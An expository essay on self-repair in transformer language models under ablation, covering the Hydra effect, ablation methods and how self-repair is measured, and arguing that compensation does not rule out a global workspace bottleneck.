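# Self-repair in transformers and the case against a single bottleneck

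## Transformers, ablation and global workspace theory

Self-repair occurs when researchers remove part of a language model during a computation and the model's answer suffers less than the part's measured contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and most layers, removing a layer reduced support for the model's preferred answer by less than the layer had contributed. In some cases a later layer contributed more once an earlier one was gone, and they named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

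Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which part of a model adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. When the experimenter removes that part, the score falls by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. The repair is usually partial and varies a good deal from word to word, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that it has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does.

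Self-repair bears on whether a transformer, the design behind most language models, contains a global workspace. In a global workspace, contents compete for a limited-capacity store, and the winning content is sent to many specialised processes that use it. If later parts of a transformer can make up for almost anything one removes, perhaps no single stage controls access to the output, though this compensation might also be a kind of competition.

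### How a transformer arrives at the next token

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token position. A lookup table called the embedding supplies the vector's starting values. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

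A layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds to the stream a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. This is how information moves from one place in the text to another. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number.

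The update rule for one layer is therefore just addition:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

or, writing z(l) for the stream after layer l, z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l). Applied through the whole stack, the rule makes the final stream equal to the embedding plus every output that any layer has added along the way. Rushing and Nanda call anything that adds its output to the stream a component, whether it is a whole attention layer, one head, an MLP layer or one neuron. Later components read only the running total. Nothing in the total marks which component an addition came from, so if two components add the same vector, either one can stand in for the other as far as the rest of the model is concerned.

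Transformer designs differ in what the MLP reads. In the equations McGrath and colleagues give, a layer's attention and MLP both read the residual stream as the previous layer left it. In other transformers, the MLP reads the stream after its own layer's attention output has been added. This matters for self-repair because an MLP can respond to the loss of an attention head only if it comes after that head.

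At the top of the stack the model turns the final stream into scores. First it normalizes. The Chinchilla model does this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its typical size (the square root of the average squared entry) and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the average entry and adds a learned offset. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

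logits = unembedding matrix × normalize(final stream)

The result is one score, or logit, per token. A function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum over all tokens, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit before they measure anything. In the example above, with the other logits unchanged, the actual fall of 0.2 cuts the odds of the correct token against any other token by 18 percent, whereas a fall of 0.5 would have cut them by 39 percent.

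If the normalizing divisor is held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the stream, and a token's logit is a sum of one term per component, called the component's direct effect. But the divisor depends on the size of the whole stream, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. Rushing and Nanda found signs of self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so neither kind of layer comes after those heads, and only the normalization can change in response to their removal.

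### Removing a component

Researchers call the removal of a component ablation. In practice, they replace the component's output with another vector because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for that output. There are three common choices of replacement. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some collection of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output from a run on a different input.

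*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the part of a component's output that varies across the chosen inputs and keep the part that is constant. If all the inputs are English sentences of the same form, these methods largely preserve the component's contribution to ordinary grammar, whereas zero ablation deletes it.

All three can also put the model in a state that no input would produce. This is fairly obvious with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. If a head adds much the same large vector on every input, the layers above it have never run without that vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing even an irrelevant component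 could, through the shared stream, give later components that do matter unfamiliar inputs.

Replacing components with zeros can also make the remaining ones look better than they are. *Through the Looking Glass* describes experiments that keep a small set of components and replace all the others. Most of what a model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing everything outside the set removes this effect, so the predicted token can have a higher logit than in the intact model.

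An average is closer to the component's usual outputs but may still be a vector the component never produces. For example, if a head writes one vector when the subject is a city and a very different one when it is a person, the mean lies between the two and matches neither.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one the component produced on a different input, but that output may not fit with the rest of the model's activations. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" as a test case. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, continues it with "John". If one head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt about two other people, the residual stream contains information about John from some components and about a different person from that head, a combination that might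 never have occurred in training.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of harm that ablation can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which leads the model to treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything it met in training. To estimate how much of the measured damage is deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm on average. Such a constant carries no information about the particular input, just like a zero or a mean, so any extra damage the usual methods do must be spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 Small on this task, spoofing accounted for most of the damage those methods measured. The least harmful constant did 11.1 percent of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that of resample ablation and 33.0 percent of that of mean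 ablation.

If ablation does damage of its own, the loss should overstate what the component contributed, which should make self-repair harder to find. McGrath and colleagues expected the loss to be at least as large as the contribution, but found it was smaller. The comparison is loose, though, because Li and Janson measured how far the model's whole prediction moved, while studies of self-repair usually follow the logit of one token, and a bad replacement can raise a single logit as easily as lower it.

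Ahmad and colleagues go a step further and place all three methods on one scale. They had models judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a partner of the opposite truth value that differs only in the attribute it asserts. Take a single neuron, and let m be the midpoint of its activations on the two statements and Δ the partner's activation minus the original's. Any replacement value v then amounts to a dose

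λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where +1 is the untouched model, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it takes on the partner statement. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then m is 3 and Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3. An experimenter who thought they had switched the neuron off would in fact have pushed it well past the value that goes with "false". A replacement value of 3 would have given a dose of exactly 0. With a different pair of statements the same zero could land somewhere else entirely, so a result from zero ablation pools doses that nobody chose.

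### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain why a person can consciously attend to very little at once even though the brain as a whole has an enormous capacity. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, compares the mind to a hall full of experts who share one blackboard. The idea came partly from artificial intelligence. In Hearsay, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s, specialized modules cooperated and competed through a shared memory to determine which sounds a speaker had made. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later described a version of the theory in terms of neurons and their connections.

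Both versions share four commitments, which *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) states together: specialised processors, competition for limited shared access, broadcast, and use of the broadcast content by whatever receives it.

The processors, Baars's experts, are each fast and reliable within a narrow range and close to useless outside it. They can all work at the same time without the person being aware of them. People parse hundreds of sentences a day this way, and even linguists cannot do it consciously.

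Competition arises because the blackboard cannot hold every message. Baars also allows processors to cooperate, so a coalition of them may win access. Dehaene (2026), summarising Baars's model in a lecture at the Collège de France, says that only one coalition sends its outputs to the workspace at any moment. A good deal of evidence supports some such limit in people. Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, discuss the attentional blink, in which someone who has just noticed one stimulus fails to notice a second one a few hundred milliseconds later, even though the first stages of visual processing may be fully intact. In their neural version of the theory, the neurons that encode the winning content stay active while inhibition silences the rest of the workspace. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing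 and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, call the onset of this state ignition and describe it as sudden and exclusive. Because the winner keeps the others out, competition in the theory is stronger than a sum of many contributions in which some are larger.

Broadcast makes the winning content available to all the other processors, or at least, as Baars puts it, to those that can understand the message. In the brain, neurons with long axons would carry this content. Mashour and colleagues insist that the workspace is a "router" spread over many regions, not located in any one node. In their account, prefrontal cortex is important but is not the only region involved, so the theory's bottleneck need not be a single indispensable part.

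The easiest commitment of global workspace theory to forget is that receivers must use the information they get. Dehaene and Changeux contrast information that runs along a fixed route and soon decays with information that can go to speech, evaluation, memory, planning or deliberate action as needed. Broadcast alone does not guarantee this use, since a receiver might ignore the message or pass along an answer that another processor had already worked out. Ablation shows only that information flows through the channel. He and Wu observe that cutting the channel cannot distinguish a receiver that computes with a message from one that forwards it.

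The four commitments are only the core of the theory. In a preface to the 2011 edition of the book, Baars complained that many discussions dealt with only a fifth of the theory, which proposes five necessary conditions for conscious events. The neural version also relies on loops of activity that sustain a content over time. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) acknowledge this in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but suggest that successive layers, and feeding each new token back into the model, may partly substitute for the loops. They were commenting on work at Anthropic that had found a set of directions in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, named the J-space, with several properties of a workspace.

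Global workspace theory primarily explains access, meaning how information becomes available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience. Dehaene and Changeux confine their review to access, and Mashour and colleagues say that the importance of the distinction "remains hotly debated". Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering the workspace, and they suspect that the demand for a further ingredient often conceals a leftover dualism. Their critics reply that even a complete account of access does not address what an experience is like. Ablation experiments can provide evidence about whether a transformer moves information in the way the theory describes, but no result would settle this dispute.

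## What a bottleneck is, and the argument from self-repair

The word "bottleneck" can mean at least four things, and self-repair has different implications for each. A system cannot produce its output without an indispensable part, whatever the other parts do. A cut set, in network mathematics, is a set of parts that every path from input to output passes through. A capacity limit restricts how much can pass at once. Selection lets some contents through and blocks others. A very small network is enough to show how these four differ.

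### Two heads and one channel

In a simple example, two attention heads, A and B, work in parallel. Each reads the input and adds 1 to a shared channel if the text mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise. An output unit reads the channel and produces "France" if the value is 1 or more. When the text mentions Paris, the channel holds 2. If an experimenter sets just one of the heads to zero, the channel drops to 1 and the output is still "France", so neither head is indispensable. The channel is a cut set because the heads can reach the output only through it, and setting it to zero always loses the answer. The two heads together are also a cut set, even though neither is indispensable.

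The heads in this network are redundant but don't self-repair, since B does the same thing whether or not A is there. The network would self-repair if B instead ran after A, read the channel first, and added 1 only if the text mentions Paris and the channel still holds 0. B would then add nothing in the intact network and 1 when A is missing. This is the most extreme form of the Hydra effect, because B makes up the whole loss. But the channel is still a cut set, because B's contribution has to go through it too.

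Now suppose the heads are side by side again but have different jobs. A outputs a number for the city (1 for Paris, 2 for Rome), and B outputs a number for the language of the text (1 for English, 2 for Italian). If the channel holds only their total, a 3 could mean either Paris and Italian or Rome and English. This capacity limit mixes the two messages without excluding either. A channel with room for two numbers would keep them separate.

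A channel that selects needs a rule for which messages to exclude. Suppose each head gives its message a strength, and the channel keeps the stronger message and discards the other. If head A sends "Paris" at strength 5 and head B sends "English" at strength 3, only "Paris" reaches the output. The channel need not be narrow, since each message could be a thousand numbers long. If the experimenter removes A, "English" gets through instead. If both heads send "Paris", removing the stronger one does not change the output, even though the channel was selecting between them.

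### Where a transformer narrows

In a transformer, the last residual vector at the answer position is a cut set for the next token. The model computes its logits only from that vector, so if an experimenter replaced it with a constant, the prediction would no longer depend on the text. The cut set is larger at earlier layers because attention heads in the remaining layers can still move information from other positions. The experimenter would have to replace the residual vectors at every position in the prompt to block every path at a middle layer.

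Ablating a component changes one term in the sum that forms the residual stream but leaves the stream in place. Any later component that compensates must write its contribution into the same stream, so even complete self-repair cannot show that the residual stream isn't a cut set.

Some researchers do call the stream a bottleneck. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate, and points out that it has far fewer dimensions (the numbers that make up the vector) than the layers have neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below therefore contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above.

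By that comparison the stream is narrow, but it has room for many messages at once. Elhage and colleagues put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Heads can write to parts of the stream that don't overlap, and a layer can send different information to different later layers. In this respect the stream is more like a cable with many wires than like Baars's blackboard, where every expert can read the same message.

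The stream is also unselective, because whatever a component writes is added to it and stays there unless a later component cancels it.

Transformers do select elsewhere. A head's attention weights at a given position sum to 1, so more weight on one earlier word leaves less for the others. But each head does this separately, without constraining the other heads. The model also selects a single token at the end of each step, and every layer can use that token at the next step. This selection is narrow, but it comes after the computation that a workspace is supposed to organise. The chosen token also isn't the only link between steps, since heads at later positions can still read what the model computed at earlier ones. The attention heads therefore aren't a workspace bottleneck, because they don't form a cut set, and neither is the last residual vector, which is a cut set but isn't selective.

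### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the argument from self-repair against a workspace can be set out in four steps:

1. A global workspace requires a single stage that gates access to the output.
2. Removing part of such a stage would cause a loss that nothing else could make good.
3. When researchers ablate components of a language model, other components make good the loss.
4. So a language model has no such stage, and hence no global workspace.

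This argument is a reconstruction, since no author seems to have published the whole of it, though parts are familiar. McGrath and colleagues call it a natural expectation that ablating important components will substantially damage a model's performance and may set off further failures. They were discussing how to interpret ablation experiments in general and drew no conclusion about workspaces. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) criticises earlier attempts to model consciousness in software because their designers labelled some central variable a "global workspace" without showing that it was functionally necessary. Someone who applies that standard to language models, and then learns how well they still perform after losing a component, could easily conclude that they have no workspace.

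There is good evidence that components compensate, although the repair is usually partial. But even if it were always complete, the conclusion would not follow from the premises. The second premise is about parts of the gating stage, but the components that researchers removed may only have fed into it. In the two-head network, someone could ablate A, then B, find no loss either time, and still have missed the channel. The argument also needs the premise that at least some of the ablated components belonged to the gating stage.

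The effect of damage also depends on the kind of stage. If every part is indispensable, then by definition nothing can compensate for the loss of one. A cut set with several members may still work when only one is left. A store with limited capacity may shrink and still be a limited store, as it would in a person who could hold three items in mind instead of four. If the stage selects among messages, removing the winner lets in the next strongest, which may have the same content. Damage to the selecting mechanism itself might even let more through, because the mechanism keeps messages out. He and Wu found, using a built workspace with a second route beside it, that a channel can be in use even when removing it has very little effect.

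So we can rely on the claim about irreparable loss only for a bottleneck made of indispensable parts. The argument's success therefore depends on whether workspace theorists require such a bottleneck.

### What the workspace gates

According to Dehaene and Naccache, a person needs the workspace to talk about a piece of information, hold it in mind, combine it with other thoughts, or apply it to whatever problem they choose. They don't say that everything a person does must go through the workspace. They count keeping one's posture, which is a kind of output, among the processes that can run automatically, without awareness.

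AFGW, a small language model that He and Wu built, shows the difference. One of its modules has records of who holds each object, and another has records of where each person is. The workspace is the only route between modules, so it is a cut set by design. To answer "Where is the football?" the model needs both sets of records, because it has to look up who holds the football and then where that person is. A question about where Jeff is needs only one set. The model answers both kinds of question in ordinary text, but when He and Wu switched the workspace off, accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both sets and by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed one.

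Some evidence points the other way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, report that unconscious priming does not influence actions and that actions need the global workspace. They also describe Baars's view that a conscious goal recruits the unconscious processes that carry it out, unless a conflicting goal interferes. If that held for all behaviour, the workspace would gate the output after all.

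But their own examples suggest a narrower claim. Unconsciously seeing the word "dog" makes it easier to identify the word "puppy" a few seconds later. When someone follows one of two streams of speech, information in the ignored stream can affect how they interpret an ambiguous word like "bank" in the stream they are following. In both cases, unconscious information affects how people perform. The claim about action is more plausible if it covers only deliberately choosing what to do and allows for unconscious influences on how one does it.

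This matters for language models because their automatic and their flexible processing would both produce the next token. A model may not need a workspace to continue a Spanish sentence in grammatical Spanish, even if it has one. If recalling that Honus Wagner played baseball is routine for a large model, the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found on such prompts is evidence about routine processing. It's hard to be sure, because there is no agreed test for which next-token predictions are routine.

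The idea of a single stage can also mislead, because the neuronal version of the theory spreads the workspace over many regions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Baars and two colleagues, who wrote in 2013 that a workspace in the brain "cannot be limited to only one anatomical hub". They proposed looking instead for a functional hub, a capacity to bind signals across several networks. A workspace like that could keep working after losing some of its tissue. If its parts compensated for the loss, that would hardly be evidence that there was no workspace.

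### Why theorists still want a bottleneck

It would be a mistake to go from this to the view that a workspace needs no bottleneck at all. The best-known checklist for AI systems includes one. It comes from a 2023 report led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, who worked with 17 co-authors. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) counts 14 indicators of consciousness in that report, which the team drew from several scientific theories, and describes the team's follow-up in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, printed in 2026, as a more formal presentation of the same method. Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory:

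- several specialised systems, or modules, that can work in parallel;
- a workspace with limited capacity, which entails a bottleneck in the flow of information and a mechanism of selective attention;
- global broadcast, so that information in the workspace is available to all the modules;
- attention that depends on the current state of the system, so that it can use the workspace to query modules one after another during a complex task.

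The item about limited capacity combines a capacity limit with selection. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, the report specifies that the workspace must have less capacity than the modules feeding into it have combined. It justifies this limit by arguing that a small common space lets modules share information more efficiently than separate links between every pair would, and forces the system to learn compact representations that work across different kinds of input. Because not everything will fit, the system also needs a way to select what goes in.

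By this standard, the residual stream may or may not be a bottleneck, depending on what one compares it with. It has far fewer dimensions than the layers below it have neurons, but it is as wide as the embedding it starts from, so it doesn't compress the model's input at a given position. The number of dimensions is also a poor measure of how much the stream can represent, because a model can pack many concepts into the same dimensions if only a few of those concepts are active at a time.

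Experiments suggest that people have a real and fairly central bottleneck. When each eye sees a different image, a person's experience switches back and forth between the two. Dehaene and Naccache also cite the psychological refractory period, in which attending to one thing delays the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. They call interference between two simultaneous tasks the signature of the central bottleneck in humans. If each task had its own machinery, one should not delay the other, so both probably need the same scarce resource.

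These experiments put a load on an intact brain, whereas ablation removes part of a model that may have no other task. The two methods can give different results, because a system with plenty of spare parts might still handle only one content at a time. A system might also collapse when it loses a single part, even if it can process a thousand contents in parallel. Evidence of self-repair therefore doesn't refute evidence of a capacity limit, and a good test for a limit would give a model two demanding tasks at once.

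How tight the limit has to be is disputed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a person whose working memory expands from seven items to ten thousand. They think it absurd that this person would stop being conscious, and suggest that the person would be "superconscious" instead. They conclude from this that a workspace need not have a bounded size. The thought experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because ten thousand is also a bound, but it does make it hard to believe that any particular small number is essential.

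They still require a bottleneck, but they place it at the entrance to the workspace. Their second condition for a workspace is that representations from the modules compete to enter it through an information bottleneck. Both the modules' activity and the workspace's current contents must influence the outcome. On this view, a workspace could hold a great deal as long as contents had to compete to get in. The entrance is probably the better place to look for a bottleneck, because a large store with a strict entrance would still force a system to rank its information, while a small store that averaged everything it received would not.

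Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare their conditions with three earlier sets, by Butlin and Long's team, Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai (2021), and Arthur Juliani and colleagues (2022). Of these, only Butlin and Long's team required limited capacity, but all three included some form of selective attention, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do. No set requires every part of the workspace to be irreplaceable, as the argument from self-repair would need. Of the four senses of bottleneck, selection has the widest support, and a finding of compensation does the least to rule it out.

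### Verdicts on plain transformers

Butlin and Long's team considered whether the residual stream might be a global workspace and concluded that it is not. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises the reasoning as a dilemma about what the modules are. If each module sits within a particular layer, it can write to the stream but cannot receive anything that later layers add, because information in a single pass only moves from earlier layers to later ones. The stream therefore does not broadcast to all the modules. If a module instead extends over many layers, its own parts communicate through the stream. This makes the stream part of the module, so the modules have no separate workspace to share.

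Self-repair plays no part in this reasoning. Under the first supposition, the problem is a lack of broadcast, and under the second, it is the lack of a boundary between workspace and modules. Both problems would remain even if no other component could compensate for an ablated one. Simon and Long explain that the indicators work as a checklist, and each additional item a system satisfies is a reason for more confidence. A missing item therefore counts against a system but does not settle the verdict.

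The second half of the dilemma seems weaker. It assumes that the workspace would have to be the whole stream, but a workspace could occupy only some of the stream's directions and leave the rest for modules' internal processing. The J-space is supposed to be roughly this kind of workspace. Its directions run through the same units as non-conscious content, whereas the brain would have specialised neurons, but Dehaene and Naccache regard this difference as an implementation detail. Anyone who agrees with them can accept the lack of an anatomical boundary, though they would still have to explain how a one-way pass achieves broadcast.

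Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assess language agents, programs that combine a language model with stored memories, plans and rules for using them, but give no verdict on a transformer by itself. They examine a group of agents from 2023 in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent kept its observations, beliefs and plans in a text file called the memory stream, and a retrieval function selected the entries that were most important, recent and relevant to the current situation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think these agents were not plausibly conscious according to global workspace theory, partly because everything an agent processed went into the memory stream, so nothing had to compete to enter it. The retrieval function was a bottleneck of sorts, but it only limited what came out of the stream.

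The residual stream works much like the memory stream. Every component adds its output to it, and attention heads select among positions when they read. If admitting everything disqualifies the memory stream, it should also disqualify the residual stream, at least when one treats the whole stream as the workspace.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a fairly easy fix for the agents. They would split the memory into separate modules for perception, belief, and desires and plans, and add a function that periodically admits 50 representations to a central workspace. Ten places would go to the most salient perceptions. Beliefs, desires and plans would compete for the other 40 based on importance, recency and relevance. An engineer could write this function in ordinary code around an existing language model. Nobody writes one into the transformer itself, but Dehaene and Naccache think training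 can produce a division between workspace and modules that the original architecture lacks, because the division is useful for flexible planning.

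## How self-repair is defined and measured

The argument from self-repair relies on the observation that when researchers ablate one component, others compensate. To check this, a researcher has to compare the ablation's actual effect with the effect it would have had if the other components had not changed. The model never runs under that condition, but the final residual stream is a sum, so the researcher can calculate the second effect by removing the ablated component's term.

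### Direct, total and compensatory effects

Choose a token and a component that writes at the last position in the prompt. The component's direct effect (DE) on the token's logit is

DE = (the component's output, after final scaling) · (the token's row of the unembedding matrix)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The scaling uses the divisor from the intact run. A component at an earlier position has no direct effect on this token, because its output can reach the last position only through an attention head.

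Ablation replaces the component's output with another vector, which has a direct effect of its own. The change is

ΔDE = DE of the replacement − DE of the original output

With zero ablation this is exactly −DE. With resample ablation it is usually close to −DE, because an output from unrelated text rarely supports the token in question. But if the prompt is about Honus Wagner and the replacement comes from a prompt about another baseball player, the new output may support "baseball" just as well, in which case the ablation removes very little.

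The total effect is the change in the logit when later components are free to respond:

Δlogit = logit in the ablated run − logit in the intact run

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In the paper's example, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Other combinations of direct effect and logit change are harder to interpret. The table below assumes that the replacement has no direct effect.

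| Head's direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no net compensation |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | repair that overshoots |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | partial repair of a negative contribution |

The meaning of a score of −0.3 depends on whether the head was supporting or opposing the token. If the head was supporting it, later components gave the token less support once the head was removed, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage and set aside. If the head was opposing it, later components took over some of the opposition. The score is also a net figure, so a repair of 0.3 might be 0.9 of repair by some components, offset by 0.6 of breakage in others.

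McGrath and colleagues approach the same quantity from the other side, by adding up what the later layers do. Their compensatory effect is

CE = sum over later layers of (DE in the ablated run − DE in the intact run)

with separate terms for attention and MLP layers. When they ablate an attention layer, they include the MLP in the same layer, on the grounds that MLPs follow attention in their model. If both read the same stream, as their equations have it, that MLP cannot respond and its term is zero, so the sum comes out the same.

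A logit can change only through some component's direct effect or through the final normalization divisor. Self-repair is therefore the compensatory effect plus a normalization term. Rushing and Nanda include the normalization term, but McGrath and colleagues' formula leaves it out. McGrath and colleagues also track the token that the intact model ranks highest, while Rushing and Nanda track the token that comes next in the text.

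### Two ways to leave the output unchanged

A logit can survive an ablation for very different reasons, and McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate them. It has an input u, a component x that copies the input, and an output

y = x + f(x, u)

where f stands for everything downstream of x. They ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to 0.

Setting x to 0 can leave y unchanged in two ways. The first is erasure, f = −x. If u is 3, the intact model has x = 3, f = −3 and y = 0. Setting x to 0 makes f equal 0 as well, so y is still 0. The second, called self-repair, is a function that equals 0 when x matches u and equals u otherwise. If u is 3, the intact model has x = 3, f = 0 and y = 3. Setting x to 0 makes f equal 3, so y is still 3.

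In both cases x has a direct effect of 3, removing it leaves the output unchanged, and Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of 3. But under erasure, unlike in the other case, the output never depended on the input. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter has to look at f in the intact model, where it is −3 under erasure and 0 in the other case.

Another test is to set x to a wrong value instead of removing it. With u at 3 and x set to 10, the erasing function cancels the 10 and y remains 0. The repairing function still adds 3, so y becomes 13. This rule for repair works only if the replacement contributes nothing, so the choice of ablation could matter a lot in a model that behaved this way.

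McGrath and colleagues thought these simple circuits modeled what they found in a real one surprisingly well. In practice, a later layer may erase only part of what an earlier layer wrote, and the same ablation can trigger both responses.

### The Hydra experiment

DeepMind trained the study's 32-layer Chinchilla model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The researchers who first found backup heads, in GPT-2 Small, suspected that dropout caused them, but the Chinchilla results show that self-repair can occur without it.

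McGrath and colleagues used a dataset of 1,209 prompts, which they call Counterfact. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model has to supply the missing fact. Known-Facts, the corpus from which Ahmad and colleagues built their true and false statements, is the same size, so the two studies may well use the same facts.

For each prompt, they ran the intact model and recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the top-ranked token. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recorded all the direct effects again. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts and averaged the results. The results varied considerably between replacements, but the ablated layer's direct effect averaged about zero. Unlike mean ablation, this procedure averages the effects of the replacements rather than the replacement outputs.

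In one example, when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. So the two responses in the toy model appeared together.

It is unclear how much of layer 18's function layer 20 took over. Layer 20 may have only raised the answer's logit, or it may also have restored information that later layers would have read from layer 18. McGrath and colleagues point out that one would need to ablate several layers at once to find out. The difference matters for a workspace, which has to supply information to other processes as well as influence the output.

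They considered these examples largely anecdotal, so they ablated every layer on every prompt and compared the direct effect with the compensatory effect. The two were closely correlated only at intermediate depths. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little direct contribution to replace. The last layers had direct effects, but few layers came after them to compensate.

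### What the 92 percent and the 70 percent measure

In this study, compensation accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the downstream changes at layer 23, where the relationship was closest. This is different from the share of the lost logit that compensation restored, which was about 70 percent at middle layers.

The 92 percent describes how well a straight line predicts the size of the compensation from layer 23's contribution to the answer, which varies across prompts. The 70 percent describes how large the compensation is relative to the loss. In a regression, this is the slope of the line, which was below 1 at every layer past layer 13.

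Either number can be high while the other is low. Suppose an experimenter removes contributions of 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts, and consider two imaginary models:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Share restored | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Compensation, model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10% | 100% |
| Compensation, model B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 70% | 31% |

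One model might compensate with perfect regularity but recover very little of the loss, while another recovers most of it, but on prompts nobody could predict. The share restored matters more for the argument against a workspace, which depends on how much of the loss the other components restore. If they restore 70 percent, the model still loses nearly a third of the contribution.

The 92 percent is also limited evidence for the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues attribute it to the Hydra effect in one passage, but they also report that the response shifts from attention to MLP layers with depth. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all the response came from MLP layers that erased less, so later attention layers took over very little.

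### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a coarse intervention, and factual prompts cover only a small part of what a language model does. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one attention head at a time and used ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to train the Pythia models. They tested three sizes of Pythia, three sizes of GPT-2, and LLaMA-7B. They used a million tokens for each model, except for GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B, where they used fewer.

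For many heads in Pythia-1B, removing the head lowered the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect, averaged over the million tokens. But an average over all tokens mostly reflects tokens on which the head does little. Rushing and Nanda therefore selected, for each head, the 2 percent of tokens (20,000) on which its direct effect was highest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, while heads in early layers showed breakage.

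Selecting the tokens on which a head is most influential affects the results. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, and Rushing and Nanda expect this to strengthen the part of self-repair that comes from normalization. Their results for the top 2 percent of tokens may therefore not hold for the same heads on other tokens.

Repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable loss, and it was very noisy. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads showed repair on average, but with enormous scatter from token to token. For the other two, the direct effect did not clearly predict how much the logit would change. One of these, head 14 in layer 20, had sizeable direct effects, so later components may have repaired it almost completely. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original contribution,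 and the model did better without the head.

They had hoped that single heads would behave more regularly than whole layers, but the heads did not. They explicitly reject the hypothesis that later components repair 70 percent of the direct effect of every late head. This doesn't contradict the Hydra study, where 70 percent was a summary for middle layers on one kind of prompt, but it does mean that the figure doesn't hold for language models in general.

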